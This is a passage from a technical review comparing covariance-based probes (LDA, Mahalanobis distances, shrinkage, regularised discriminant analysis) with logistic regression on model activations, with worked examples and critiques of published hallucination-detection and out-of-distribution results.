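Shrinkage and truncation help when there are too few examples, while the Minimum Covariance Determinant helps when some examples are mislabelled or have extreme activations. It uses the subset of a given size, often a little more than half of the examples, whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant. The mean and rescaled covariance of this tightly packed subset become the estimates. A common algorithm starts from a random subset, computes every example's Mahalanobis distance from it, keeps the closest examples as the new subset, and repeats until the subset stops changing.

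Minimum Covariance Determinant estimation makes a shortage of data worse because it can estimate the covariance from as few as half the examples. Half of 8,192 examples is 4,096, and the covariance of 4,096 examples in 4,096 dimensions is singular. The determinant is then zero for every subset of that size, so minimizing it doesn't favor any of them. This is a good reason to reduce the dimension first, as robust density estimation does. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2024) describes that method as applying PCA, fitting a Minimum Covariance Determinant estimate to each class and using the Mahalanobis distance in the reduced space. Robust density estimation therefore has the same bias as PCA. It can also discard examples that are unusual but genuine, for instance if a class consists of a large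 cluster and a small one.

### Between separate and tied covariances

Friedman's regularised discriminant analysis is a compromise between QDA's separate matrices and LDA's tied one. For classes of equal size, it first mixes each class's matrix S_k with the tied matrix S,

S_k(β) = (1 − β)S_k + βS,

and then shrinks the result towards a multiple of the identity with weight α. The extremes are familiar methods. With α = 0, β = 0 gives QDA and β = 1 gives LDA. With α = 1, β = 1 gives the nearest-mean rule, and β = 0 gives a version of it that scales each distance by the average variance of the class.

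Moving most of the way from QDA to LDA removes most of the noise from estimating two matrices. In the earlier example of two classes with equal covariances, where QDA had an AUROC of 0.62, setting β = 0.9 makes the difference between the matrices a tenth as large. The noise shrinks in proportion, and AUROC rises to roughly 0.95.

The compromise is most valuable when the covariances differ. Friedman simulated three classes with the same mean but very different covariances, using 40 dimensions and 40 training examples in total. LDA misclassified 63% of new examples, QDA 43% and the regularised version 12%. Cross-validation chose an average β of only 0.05 and an average α of 0.60, so the method kept the classes' covariance matrices nearly separate but shrank each one strongly towards the identity.

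He also classified 38 wines by region from 14 taste ratings. The estimated error was 18% for the regularised method, 26% for LDA and 36% for QDA. When he trained on half the wines, the errors rose to 21%, 50% and 59%.

### What the remedies cannot do for a one-class score

Shrinkage repairs a one-class score that would otherwise be unusable. With 1,000 reference examples in 4,096 dimensions, the pseudo-inverse gives zero weight to deviations in directions where the reference examples don't vary. The shrunken covariance gives these deviations a weight of 1/(αm), so they affect the score.

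But the link to ridge regression doesn't hold for a one-class score, because it has no δ. A better covariance estimate can't help much, since even with a perfect covariance, the AUROC is only 0.53 at Δ = 3 in 4,096 dimensions.

Strong shrinkage can also make the score depend mostly on the high-variance directions. In the earlier example, half of the activations' variance is in 1% of the directions. If the second class is shifted by 3 standard deviations along one of those directions, the score at α = 1, which is the Euclidean distance from the mean, has an AUROC of about 0.74. Keeping only those 1% of directions with PCA gives about the same AUROC. If the shift is along one of the other 99%, both scores have an AUROC of about 0.50.

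Without examples of the second class, a researcher can't tell which of these cases applies. The available methods for choosing α use only the reference set. Ledoit and Wolf's formula minimises the error of the covariance estimate. For tasks without labels, Chi and Lange choose the amount of regularisation that makes held-out examples most likely under the fitted Gaussian. Both methods would pick the same α wherever the second class was.

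## When activations are not Gaussian with equal covariance

If activations don't follow the Gaussian model behind LDA, logistic regression can be more accurate than even a well-shrunken LDA probe because it assumes less about the data. More training data doesn't fix this mismatch. When activations do fit the Gaussian model, logistic regression needs more examples than LDA to reach the same accuracy.

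### What each method assumes

LDA makes two assumptions, that each class is Gaussian and that the classes share one covariance matrix. Together they imply that the log-odds are linear in the activation:

log [P(class 1 | x) / P(class 0 | x)] = w·x + b.

Logistic regression assumes only this equation and makes no assumption about the distribution of x. *Discriminative classification with generative features* (2025) sets out the usual terms for this difference. LDA is a generative classifier because it models the features and labels jointly and then applies Bayes' rule, while logistic regression is discriminative because it models the probability of the label directly.

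Many classes that are far from Gaussian still have linear log-odds. Suppose an activation has two independent coordinates, each with an exponential distribution, which starts at zero and has a long right tail. Both coordinates have mean 1 in class 0. In class 1, the first has mean 10 and the second has mean 2. The log-odds are 0.9x₁ + 0.5x₂ plus a constant, so logistic regression finds the best weights if it has enough data.

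LDA divides each difference in means by the average variance within a class, which gives weights of 0.18 for the first coordinate and 0.40 for the second. The first coordinate's long tail inflates its variance, so LDA relies mostly on the second, although the first is far more informative. LDA's AUROC is 0.903, compared with 0.925 for logistic regression, and the difference remains however much data is used.

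If the log-odds are not linear in the activations, LDA and logistic regression are both wrong. Logistic regression then finds the linear score with the lowest logistic loss. That score may not have the highest accuracy or AUROC, so logistic regression isn't guaranteed to beat LDA.

### What unequal covariances can explain

Unequal covariances make the log-odds quadratic, which violates the assumptions of both LDA and logistic regression. But they can't explain why LDA would have a lower AUROC than logistic regression. For two Gaussian classes, the linear probe with the highest signal-to-noise ratio also has the highest AUROC. Its direction is Σ_W⁻¹δ, where Σ_W is the average of the two covariance matrices. With equal class sizes and unlimited data, LDA uses this direction, so no other linear probe can have a higher AUROC.

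The threshold can still be wrong even when the direction is right. Lee and Wang, in *Does Modeling Lead to More Accurate Classification?*, study the case in which one class's covariance is a multiple of the other's. The best linear rule keeps the usual direction but moves the threshold away from the midpoint between the means. Suppose the scores have a standard deviation of 1 in one class and 2 in the other, with means 2 apart. Moving the threshold from the midpoint to the best position reduces the error from 23.4% to 23.0%.

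Unequal covariances matter much more when the class means coincide, because every linear probe is then at chance. Cohen and colleagues trained a small network with squared activations on two such classes in 100 dimensions. With 200,000 examples, it reached 91.1% accuracy on new data, close to that of the best possible quadratic rule. They also found that classes are usually easier to tell apart when their covariances have different directions than when the directions are the same and the variances differ slightly. A linear probe that does well on real activations is evidence that the class means differ, but it doesn't show that the covariances are equal.

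### Efron's comparison

Bradley Efron worked out in 1975 how much LDA gains when its assumptions hold. Pang, Du and Zhu (2018), in *Max-Mahalanobis Linear Discriminant Analysis Networks*, restate his theorem. Both classes are exactly Gaussian with the same covariance, the number of dimensions is fixed, and the number of training examples n goes to infinity. Both methods then approach the lowest possible error. Efron compared their excess errors, meaning how far each is above that minimum, and defined the relative efficiency of logistic regression as

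(expected excess error of LDA) / (expected excess error of logistic regression).

The excess errors shrink in proportion to 1/n, so an efficiency of 0.5 means that logistic regression needs twice as many examples. Lee and Wang reproduce Efron's values for classes of equal size:

| Separation Δ | Lowest possible error | Relative efficiency | Examples needed, relative to LDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.9% | 0.995 | 1.01 |
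| 2 | 15.9% | 0.899 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 6.7% | 0.641 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 2.3% | 0.343 | 2.9 |

The efficiency falls because logistic regression learns mainly from ambiguous examples. Each example's contribution to the precision of the weights is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is its predicted probability of belonging to class 1. This is largest at p = 0.5 and close to zero for confidently classified examples. At Δ = 3, the average of p(1 − p) is about a fifth of its maximum. LDA also uses the confidently classified examples, because every activation helps it estimate the means and the covariance.

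The efficiency depends on the number of dimensions only when one class is larger than the other. With 90% of the examples in one class and Δ = 3, Lee and Wang list an efficiency of 0.667 for one dimension and 0.511 in the limit of many dimensions.

Logistic regression's large relative disadvantage can be small in absolute terms. With 20 examples per dimension and Δ = 3, Lee and Wang's formula for the excess error implies error rates of about 7.4% for LDA and 7.8% for logistic regression. In their simulations of five-dimensional Gaussian classes, with sample sizes from 50 to 1,000, the methods ranked as the theory predicts.

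That is at least ten examples per dimension, far more than most studies of 4,096-dimensional activations have. Efron's theorem does not cover samples with fewer examples than dimensions, or the effects of shrinkage and penalties. It does show that making fewer assumptions does not guarantee that logistic regression will do better.

### Ng and Jordan's two regimes

Ng and Jordan's *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (2001) challenged the common view that discriminative methods are almost always better. It compared logistic regression with naive Bayes, which treats features as independent within each class. For continuous features, their version of naive Bayes fits a Gaussian to each feature, with the same variance in both classes. This makes it LDA with a diagonal covariance, the independence rule that Bickel and Levina studied.

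Their theory doesn't require the data to be Gaussian. It has two parts:

- With unlimited data, the discriminative classifier has an error no higher than that of naive Bayes, because it picks the best of all linear classifiers and naive Bayes is one of them.
- To get close to its own final error, naive Bayes may need a number of examples that grows only with log d, where d is the number of features. Logistic regression needs a number that grows in proportion to d.

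Increasing the number of features d from 100 to 10,000 doubles log d but multiplies d by 100. Naive Bayes can therefore lead in small samples and fall behind in large ones.

The log d result requires that neither class be too rare and that each continuous feature lie between 0 and 1, with at least some minimum variance within a class. The naive Bayes score must also not often fall close to zero, where a small estimation error would change the decision. This last condition holds, for example, if a fixed share of the features differ between the classes and the features are independent within each class. The guarantee can fail if only a few features differ or if the features are strongly correlated.

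The first part also applies to a classifier that minimises the number of training errors. Standard logistic regression instead minimises the logistic loss, which is easier to compute. *Revisiting Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (2023) repeats the analysis with the logistic loss and again finds that the number of examples must grow in proportion to the number of dimensions.

Ng and Jordan tested their prediction on 15 small public datasets, averaging over 1,000 random splits of each. Naive Bayes usually did better with few training examples, and logistic regression usually caught up or overtook it as the number grew. In a few cases logistic regression didn't catch up, mostly on datasets too small to show what would happen with more examples.

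A Mahalanobis probe with a full covariance matrix doesn't get the log d advantage of naive Bayes because, as Ng and Jordan point out, that matrix is singular when there are fewer examples than dimensions. Shrinking the covariance towards a diagonal matrix makes the probe more like naive Bayes and may recover some of the advantage.

Ng and Jordan also used logistic regression without a penalty. When many boundaries separated the training classes perfectly, they picked one at random. A penalty is a much more sensible way to choose among these boundaries, so the lead of naive Bayes in small samples could be smaller against the logistic probes that researchers now use.

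If activations were Gaussian with equal covariance across classes, LDA with a tied, well-regularised covariance should do at least as well as logistic regression on a large labelled dataset. If it does worse, that suggests either that the activations don't fit this model or that the logistic probe was tuned more carefully.

### How activations depart from the model

Transformer activations can depart from the Gaussian model in several ways, and each causes a different kind of damage.

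Language model activations often have a few coordinates with much larger values than the rest, especially at the first token of a text. Plain LDA corrects for their large variance, but they can make shrinkage ineffective. Suppose we have 8,192 Gaussian examples with 4,096 uncorrelated coordinates, of which 4 have a variance of 10,000 and the rest have a variance of 1.

The four large coordinates dominate the Ledoit–Wolf formula, which gives α ≈ 0.0007. This leaves the other 4,092 coordinates almost unregularised. The smallest estimated variances among the ordinary directions rise only from 0.086 to 0.093, although their true value is 1. If the researcher standardises the coordinates first, the formula gives an α close to 1.

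Some activations may lie much farther from their class mean than others in every direction at once. If 1% of the examples are ten times as far from the mean as the rest, they supply about half of the estimated variance. In a set of 8,192 examples, that half comes from about 82 activations, which span at most 82 directions, so the covariance estimate is much noisier than you would expect from the sample size.

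Even when lengths vary, Σ⁻¹δ can still be the direction with the highest AUROC. This holds if lengths vary in the same way in both classes, and independently of direction after whitening, because the distribution of scores w·x then has the same shape for every w, apart from scale. In that case LDA, unlike a one-class distance, suffers only because its estimates are worse.

Activations may have **low effective rank**, with nearly all their variance in a small share of the directions. This is compatible with LDA's assumptions, since a Gaussian can have this shape too, but it makes distances sensitive to small differences between new data and the training data. Along a direction with a standard deviation of 0.01, a shift of 0.1 adds 100 to D², which is more than the usual standard deviation of D² in 4,096 dimensions, about 91.

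A class can mix several topics. A set of true statements might contain sentences about cities and sentences about chemistry, with activations in two separate clusters. Suppose the clusters are equally sized and centered at −5 and +5 along some direction, each with a standard deviation of 1. Their combined mean is 0 and their combined variance is 26. A typical member at +5 has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 25/26, or about 0.96. An activation at 0 has a distance of 0, so its Mahalanobis score marks it as the most typical example possible, although the reference set has almost nothing there.

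LDA handles mixed topics better. If true and false statements cover the same topics in the same proportions, differences between topics add to the within-class covariance but not to δ, the difference between class means, so LDA gives less weight to the directions that separate topics. If one class has more statements about chemistry, the topic also affects δ, and both LDA and logistic regression may partly learn to detect chemistry.

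### How one extreme activation affects each fit

Suppose two classes in two dimensions have means (−1.5, 0) and (1.5, 0), with 100 examples each, and the sample covariance is the identity. The means are 3 apart, and LDA uses only the first coordinate, with an AUROC of 0.98.

Replacing one example of the second class with an activation at (31.5, 30), far out but on the correct side of the boundary, raises the estimated variances from 1 to about 5.5 and the covariance between the coordinates from 0 to about 4.5. Because the two classes share the covariance matrix, this also affects distances from the first class mean, although the extreme example belongs to the other class. For an activation 3 units from that mean along the diagonal, the squared Mahalanobis distance falls from 9 to 0.9.

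The LDA direction changes from (1, 0) to about (1, −0.78). The second coordinate carries no information about the class, but LDA now gives it a large weight to cancel a correlation caused by a single example. AUROC on ordinary examples falls from 0.98 to 0.95.

In a logistic fit, the size of each example's gradient is the length of its activation times the probability that the classifier gives to the wrong class. Before the replacement, the log-odds in this problem are 3x₁. The extreme example has log-odds of 94.5, so the probability of the wrong class is about 10⁻⁴¹. Its gradient is therefore practically zero, and the logistic direction stays where it was.

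An extreme activation has more pull when it is closer to the boundary. At (1.5, 30), the log-odds are 4.5 and the pull is about 0.3, which is still less than the pull of many ordinary examples near the boundary. But if the activation at (31.5, 30) has the wrong label, its pull is about 43. Logistic regression is therefore robust to extreme examples that it classifies correctly, but not to mislabeled ones.

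Lee and Wang found a similar trade-off between two support vector machines, which are also linear classifiers. One penalises examples on the wrong side of a margin in proportion to their distance from it, and the other in proportion to the square of that distance. On clean Gaussian data at Δ = 3, the squared version had an efficiency of 0.678 relative to LDA, compared with 0.541 for the plain version. As they flipped more of the training labels, the plain version overtook the squared one. Methods that are more efficient on clean data tend to be more vulnerable to bad examples.

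### Evidence from image models

The most detailed evidence that non-Gaussian activations harm Mahalanobis scores comes from image classifiers. Müller and Hein investigated why the minimum-distance score detects unfamiliar images well in some networks and badly in others. They measured the share of unfamiliar images wrongly accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of familiar ones, so lower is better. On the NINCO set of unfamiliar images, the share was 31.3% for one vision transformer and 58.2% for a Swin transformer, although the Swin network was more accurate at classification.

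One test of the Gaussian model compared the lengths of real activations with those of artificial ones drawn from Gaussians with the fitted class means and tied covariance. The artificial lengths varied little, as expected in 1,024 dimensions. In the Swin network, the real lengths varied far more, within classes and between them. Activations along individual directions also had heavier tails than a Gaussian, and the class variances differed from the shared one. The vision transformer with the good score fitted the model much better on all these measures.

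The researchers then directly scaled the activations of unfamiliar images. The detector detected more of these images when the activations were longer and fewer when they were shorter. This is stronger evidence than a correlation between networks, because scaling left the directions of the activations unchanged.

Their remedy, Mahalanobis++, divides every activation by its length before fitting the means and covariance:

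z = x / ‖x‖.

Across 44 models and five test sets, this lowered the average share of unfamiliar images mistaken for familiar ones from 42.5% to 34.9%. It helped in 41 of the models. In the Swin network, the share for NINCO fell from 58.2% to 31.3%. The activations also became more Gaussian, and the mismatch between the class variances and the shared variance fell by about half.

Two of the three exceptions were vision transformers whose activation lengths were already roughly what a Gaussian predicts. In one of them, normalising raised the average share from 25.7% to 28.3%. Normalising discards any information in the length, so it can hurt when the lengths need little correction. It helped the relative Mahalanobis distance less, lowering the average share from 41.8% to 38.9%, and made that method considerably worse in some older convolutional networks.

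Janiak and colleagues treat the amount of normalisation as adjustable. They divide by a power of the length,

z = x / ‖x‖^β,

so that β = 0 leaves activations unchanged and β = 1 gives them all the same length. With β = 0.5, two activations of lengths 100 and 25 get lengths of 10 and 5, which halves the ratio between them. The best β differed between models and datasets.

They choose β without any unfamiliar images, using two properties of the familiar ones. One is the local intrinsic dimensionality, an estimate of how many directions the activations vary in within a small neighbourhood. The other is how steeply the within-class variances fall from the widest direction to the narrowest. Across models, detection was generally better when the product of these two was lower, so they pick the β that gives the lowest product. This typically beat both fixed choices, but the link is a correlation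 and could fail to hold for a model trained differently.

### What would have to hold in language models

These experiments concern unfamiliar images and the minimum-distance score. They don't involve language models or compare LDA with logistic regression on two labelled classes. The same remedy would help a probe on a language model only if several conditions held.

The activations' lengths would have to vary more than a fitted Gaussian predicts. In 4,096 dimensions with equal variances, the lengths of Gaussian vectors with mean zero vary by only about 1%. Lengths can vary more when the variance is concentrated in fewer directions, so the comparison should use artificial activations drawn from a Gaussian with the fitted covariance, as Müller and Hein did.

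The length would also have to carry little information about the class. If false statements tended to produce longer activations than true ones, normalising would remove a useful signal. A researcher can check this by computing the AUROC of the length alone.

Finally, if a few coordinates dominate an activation's length, normalising can add the kind of variation it is meant to remove. Suppose one coordinate varies between 80 and 120, while the other 4,095 together have a length of about 32. Dividing by the total length would then rescale those 4,095 coordinates by factors that can differ by more than 40% between examples, because of the one large coordinate. Standardising the coordinates first, or dropping the large ones, would avoid this.

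Llama, Mistral and Qwen models already perform a similar step. Before each attention and feed-forward block, they divide the activation by its root-mean-square value and then multiply each coordinate by a learned weight. Activations taken after the division but before the multiplication have nearly constant length. Any comparison with a logistic probe should give both probes the same input, since the logistic probe may benefit too.

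A simulation like Müller and Hein's could also test whether non-Gaussian activations cause LDA's deficit. A researcher could draw artificial activations from Gaussians with the fitted means and tied covariance, matching the number of real ones, then train both probes on each set with the same tuning. If LDA trails only on the real activations, their departure from the Gaussian model is the likely cause. If it also trails on the artificial ones, the more likely cause is the covariance estimate or the way its shrinkage was chosen.

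## Comparisons on the same activations

Lee and colleagues came close to directly testing LDA against logistic regression with their hallucination probes, and logistic regression scored 0.032 AUROC higher. Other studies compared Mahalanobis distances with linear or neural probes, but the methods usually differed in training labels, layers or amount of tuning.

### LDA and logistic regression on hallucinations

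Lee and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, with labelled answers from TruthfulQA and labelled dialogue replies from HaluEval-Dialogue and FaithDial. They fed these existing factual and hallucinated texts through each model, rather than having the models generate answers, and recorded the last token's activation. They standardised the coordinates and ran five-fold cross-validation, so each fit used 80% of a dataset.

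The table gives mean AUROCs over the nine combinations of model and dataset. The last column converts each one into a signal-to-noise ratio, assuming Gaussian scores.

| Probe | Mean AUROC | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Whitening, then penalised logistic regression | 0.790 | 1.14 |
| Projection onto δ | 0.834 | 1.37 |
| LDA with Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage | 0.920 | 1.99 |
| Unregularised logistic regression | 0.928 | 2.07 |
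| Logistic regression on 100 principal components | 0.929 | 2.08 |
| Penalised logistic regression (C = 0.001) | 0.952 | 2.35 |

The 0.928 for unregularised logistic regression is uncertain, because another table in the same paper lists 0.950 under that label. If the higher figure is right, the penalty barely helps on these models. But the researchers also varied C directly on instruction-tuned versions of them, where the stronger penalty clearly helped.

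The datasets differ greatly in how many examples they have per dimension. The next table shows the dimension ratio γ for the two models with 4,096 dimensions, and AUROCs averaged over all three models.

| Dataset | Examples | Used in each fit | γ | Projection onto δ | Unregularised logistic | Penalised logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 4,135 | 3,308 | 1.24 | 0.818 | 0.919 | 0.940 |
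| FaithDial | 5,848 | 4,678 | 0.88 | 0.817 | 0.936 | 0.954 |
| HaluEval-Dialogue | 20,000 | 16,000 | 0.26 | 0.866 | 0.929 | 0.961 |

TruthfulQA and FaithDial lie on either side of γ = 1, where unshrunk LDA does worst. Qwen has 3,584 dimensions, so its ratios are slightly lower, from 1.08 down to 0.22.

Even HaluEval may supply less information about the covariance than its size suggests, because its examples come in pairs that share a dialogue and differ in the reply. If the shared dialogue accounts for 90% of the variance along some direction, 16,000 activations estimate that variance only as precisely as about 8,800 independent ones would, and the effective γ is about 0.46.

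The penalty improved logistic regression most on HaluEval, by 0.032, compared with about 0.02 on the two smaller datasets. If the penalty only made up for a shortage of samples, the smaller datasets should have gained more. One possible reason they didn't is that an unpenalised logistic fit tends to be least reliable when a boundary can only just separate the training classes, which can happen with several examples per dimension. The two smaller datasets have fewer than two examples per dimension, so a linear boundary could almost certainly separate their classes perfectly even if the labels were random. The unpenalised weights then grow without limit, and the result depends partly on when the software stops fitting.

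### Two results that are easy to misread

Lee and colleagues report the 0.834 in a column headed "Fisher" and call this probe the optimal one-dimensional classifier. However, Fisher's direction is Σ⁻¹δ, and according to the caption, the column uses a projection onto the raw δ. The probe is therefore a difference-in-means probe, and it trails penalised logistic regression by 0.118. LDA trails logistic regression by 0.032, roughly a quarter as much.

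For the second result, the researchers estimated δ on the training examples only, subtracted each activation's component along δ, and trained a new logistic probe on what was left. AUROC fell to 0.499. They conclude that the signal is overwhelmingly a shift in the mean.

A linear probe could hardly have done anything else. The subtraction gives both classes the same training mean. Suppose a logistic probe starts with all its weights at zero, so that it assigns every example the probability π₁, the share of class 1 in the data. With labels yᵢ of 0 and 1, the gradient of its total loss is

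Σᵢ (π₁ − yᵢ) xᵢ = n π₁ (x̄ − μ₁),

where x̄ is the overall mean and μ₁ is the mean of class 1. When the class means are equal, this is zero. The logistic loss has a single lowest value, so zero weights are already the best fit, with or without a penalty. The probe then gives every example the same score.

This would happen no matter how useful the remaining directions were in combination with δ. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the second coordinate was useless alone but raised AUROC from 0.92 to 0.99 when combined with the first, so removing the first would also have left a linear probe at chance. Lee and colleagues observed the same kind of gain from combining directions in real activations, where adding just four to δ raised mean AUROC from 0.834 to 0.891.

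A nonlinear probe trained after the removal would be more informative because it could detect a difference in spread. The study instead tested a neural network with 256 hidden units on the complete activations, and it came within 0.002 of penalised logistic regression in all nine conditions. This is reasonable evidence that a curved boundary adds little here, although a few thousand examples may be too few for a network to learn a quadratic boundary in 4,096 dimensions.

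### How much of the gap comes from estimation?

LDA's mean AUROC is 73% of the way from the δ projection's to penalised logistic regression's. Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that about 73% of the gap reflects the difficulty of estimating a covariance matrix in high dimensions. The share is 63% when measured by signal-to-noise ratio.

Both figures are consistent with their reading, but neither establishes it. A difference-in-means probe doesn't estimate a covariance matrix, so errors in that estimate can't affect it. Moving from δ to LDA therefore shows how much correcting for correlations helps, even with an imperfect estimate. Measuring how much the imperfection hurts performance would require keeping the method fixed and changing the quality of the estimate, for example by varying the sample size or the shrinkage.

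The whitening result is better evidence that errors in estimating the covariance hurt a probe's performance. Whitening the training activations makes their covariance the identity, so the term that ridge regression adds to the covariance only rescales it. Ridge regression on whitened data therefore finds the same direction as unshrunk LDA at any penalty, and a strongly penalised logistic fit should come close to that direction. In effect, whitening removes the shrinkage that the penalty would have provided.

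We can check this against the formula for the error of LDA with an estimated mean and covariance, assuming Gaussian classes and, where there are fewer examples than dimensions, a spherical true covariance. If the true separation is 2.35, the value implied by the best probe, the formula predicts a mean AUROC of about 0.76 for the nine conditions. If the separation is 3, it predicts about 0.82. The measured value of 0.790 is between these, so estimation error alone could account for the drop in AUROC from whitening.

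That leaves the 0.032 between shrunken LDA and logistic regression. Lee and colleagues suggest that it may reflect non-Gaussian structure or an implicit selection of features by the L2 penalty. The amount of shrinkage is another candidate. When the weights are small, penalised logistic regression behaves like ridge regression with a penalty of about

r ≈ 4/(nC),

provided the software multiplies C by the loss summed over all examples, as is common. With C = 0.001 this gives r ≈ 1.2 on TruthfulQA, 0.86 on FaithDial and 0.25 on HaluEval. The standardised coordinates have a variance of about 1, so the equivalent LDA shrinkage α is roughly 0.55, 0.46 and 0.20.

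The Ledoit–Wolf formula probably gave a much smaller α. If the activations had half their variance in 1% of the directions, the rule of thumb α ≈ γ/(γ + v), with v ≈ 24, would give 0.05 on TruthfulQA and 0.01 on HaluEval. We don't know the real spread of the eigenvalues, but a large spread would leave LDA with far less regularisation than its competitor. Rerunning LDA with α between 0.2 and 0.6 would test this and take little compute.

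The study's results with partial least squares support the same conclusion. This method builds a few features from the activations. The first is the projection onto δ, and the later ones use the covariance matrix S to add the directions Sδ, S²δ and so on. Logistic regression reached a mean AUROC of 0.910 on two of these features and 0.941 on five. The directions depend only on the class means and the covariance, which LDA also uses. Yet the five-feature probe recovered about two thirds of LDA's remaining deficit, and its logistic regression fitted only five weights and an intercept.

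With 200 or fewer labelled examples, a probe restricted to three partial-least-squares features outperformed logistic regression on the complete activations, but logistic regression was ahead from 500 examples onward.

The case for non-Gaussian activations is weaker. Normality tests rejected a Gaussian shape for both classes in every condition, but with thousands of examples such tests detect departures too small to matter. Excess kurtosis, which is zero for a Gaussian, ranged from −1.1 to +0.2. Tails heavy enough to distort LDA would have produced large positive values. A value of −1.1 could come from a class of two equal clusters about 3.4 standard deviations apart, which would fit a mixture of topics.

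Running LDA on the 200 coordinates selected for the study's sparse probes could help separate the two explanations. Logistic regression on those coordinates still reached 0.933. LDA would have at least 16 examples per dimension, enough to make covariance errors minor. If LDA still trailed logistic regression, the shape of the distributions would be a more convincing explanation.

### Separate covariances for the two classes

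Lee and colleagues also built a probe from the difference between the two classes' covariance matrices. Its mean AUROC was 0.834, the same as the δ projection's and far below that of penalised logistic regression. Unlike QDA, the probe uses the matrix difference to choose a subspace and then classifies within it, so it could benefit from a mean difference that happens to lie there.

On TruthfulQA, the two classes' 20 largest covariance eigenvalues had a correlation of 0.96 to 0.98, which the researchers cite as evidence that the covariances are nearly the same. But similar eigenvalues don't show that the classes vary in the same directions. A class with variances of 100 and 1 along two axes has the same eigenvalues as a class with variances of 1 and 100, although the two classes vary most in perpendicular directions. The close match between the neural network and logistic regression is stronger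 evidence that differences in covariance matter little for this task.

Estimating separate matrices would be difficult anyway. With evenly split classes, each fit has about 1,650 examples per class on TruthfulQA and about 2,340 on FaithDial. Both numbers are below 3,584, so the class covariances are singular for all three models.

In *Bolster Hallucination Detection via Prompt-Guided Data Augmentation*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by reducing each class's covariance to five principal components. Their method, PALE, first prompts a language model to write truthful and hallucinated answers to the same questions, which saves the cost of human labelling. It then fits a Gaussian to the activations of each kind of answer and scores a new answer by the difference between its two Mahalanobis distances.

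Five variances per class are easy to estimate, but the truncation can discard much of the class difference, because the score uses only the part of δ that lies along the five highest-variance directions of either class. On TruthfulQA, Lee and colleagues found that a probe on five principal components had an AUROC of 0.795, compared with 0.940 for penalised logistic regression on all the coordinates.

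PALE's scores on the Llama model ranged from 0.579 on CoQA, a set of conversational questions, to 0.853 on TyDi QA, which covers several languages. It scored 0.732 on TruthfulQA. These figures are not comparable with those of Lee and colleagues, because PALE was trained on answers written on request and then tested on answers the model generated itself.

The results also don't show that PALE beats a good linear probe. None of Li and colleagues' 11 baselines is a logistic regression with a tuned penalty. The closest baselines find a truth direction without labels or train a classifier on automatically assigned labels. On TruthfulQA, asking the Llama model to assess its own answer did better than PALE, at 0.818, and six baselines beat PALE on CoQA.

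In a separate chart, the Mahalanobis score outperforms a "direct binary classifier" on all four datasets. It is unclear from the description whether this classifier is linear and how strongly it was regularised. Li and colleagues justify their score on the grounds that neural network classifiers tend to overfit such data, but a regularisation penalty can also control overfitting.

Their test of one-class training is more useful. Training on both truthful and hallucinated answers improved AUROC by an average of 11.7% over using truthful answers alone, and by 39.0% over hallucinated answers alone. This agrees with the argument that measuring distance from one reference set leaves much of the information in the difference between the classes unused.

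The published formula subtracts the distance to the truthful answers from the distance to the hallucinated ones, so a hallucination should get a low score, but the accompanying text and worked examples give hallucinations high scores. Checking the sign is therefore important when reimplementing the score, because reversing it turns an AUROC of 0.73 into 0.27.

### Ready-made answers and generated answers

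The advantage of logistic regression over LDA may also depend on the use of ready-made answers. Lee and colleagues ran a small test on 817 answers that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct generated to TruthfulQA questions, 447 of them factual. Projection onto the δ learned from ready-made answers had an AUROC of 0.477, which is indistinguishable from chance given a standard error of about 0.02 for a sample of this size. The cosine between the mean differences for ready-made and generated answers was −0.095, so they were almost perpendicular.

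Directions also differed between datasets. The mean differences learned from two halves of TruthfulQA with different question categories had an average cosine similarity of 0.85, compared with 0.12 between datasets. The researchers think different kinds of hallucination may produce different directions, though differences in format could also contribute.

These transfer failures involve δ itself, so a poor covariance correction can't explain them. They don't show whether LDA or logistic regression would do better if both were trained on generated answers. The study extended its logistic probes to 25 models with up to 70 billion parameters, but the LDA average comes from the three original models.

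In an earlier comparison, Marks and Tegmark report that their mass-mean probes, including the covariance-corrected version that coincides with LDA, classified simple statements about as accurately as logistic regression. The statements were short and unambiguous and followed a fixed template, such as one saying that one number is larger than another. In the larger models, true and false statements separated visibly along the first two principal components.

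When most of the difference between classes lies in a few high-variance directions, many linear probes will find it, so similar results on such data are weak evidence about harder tasks. The samples were also small for estimating a full covariance matrix. The number-comparison set has 1,980 examples, far fewer than the 5,120 dimensions of LLaMA-2-13B, so the ordinary inverse in the corrected probe's formula doesn't exist.

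### Distances as inputs to a regression

Mahalanobis distances can be useful even when they work poorly as final scores. In *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*, Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025) tried to predict the quality of answers generated by Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma 2 9B on 11 datasets of questions and summaries. They measured success by discarding answers from the most to the least uncertain and tracking the average quality of the rest. This gives a ratio that is 1 for a perfect order and 0 for a random one.

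The distance between an answer's averaged activation and the training mean usually had a ratio near or below zero. It gave a meaningful signal only on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and the probability the model assigned to its answer did better there.

Vazhentsev and colleagues then computed a distance for every token and averaged the distances. This keeps information about how much the activations vary within an answer, which averaging the activations first would have lost. It also gives the covariance estimate more samples. A few thousand averaged answers barely span 4,096 dimensions, while the same answers can easily contain 100,000 tokens, even if those tokens are far from independent.

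The token-level version did better on every dataset except one collection of dialogue summaries, where all the distance methods performed about equally. Limiting its reference set to tokens from answers that passed a quality check raised the ratio by 0.2 to 0.3 on TruthfulQA and on a set of medical questions.

Their final method adds a step that needs quality labels. It computes the average token distance at each layer, reduces these distances to ten principal components and fits a linear regression to the quality of the answers. The regression can give a layer's distance a positive or negative weight, so it can correct for layers where bad answers lie unusually close to the reference mean. A version that uses the relative Mahalanobis distance, with all generated tokens from a separate dataset as the background, usually did better still.

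The hidden-state baseline was SAPLMA, a small neural network trained on the middle layer's activations to predict whether an answer is true. On Llama, the regression on relative distances beat SAPLMA in 13 of 16 combinations of dataset and quality measure, with an average ratio of 0.35 compared with 0.29. The leading variants also used the probability of the answer, which raised the average to 0.41. That probability isn't part of the activations, so 0.35 against 0.29 is the cleaner comparison.

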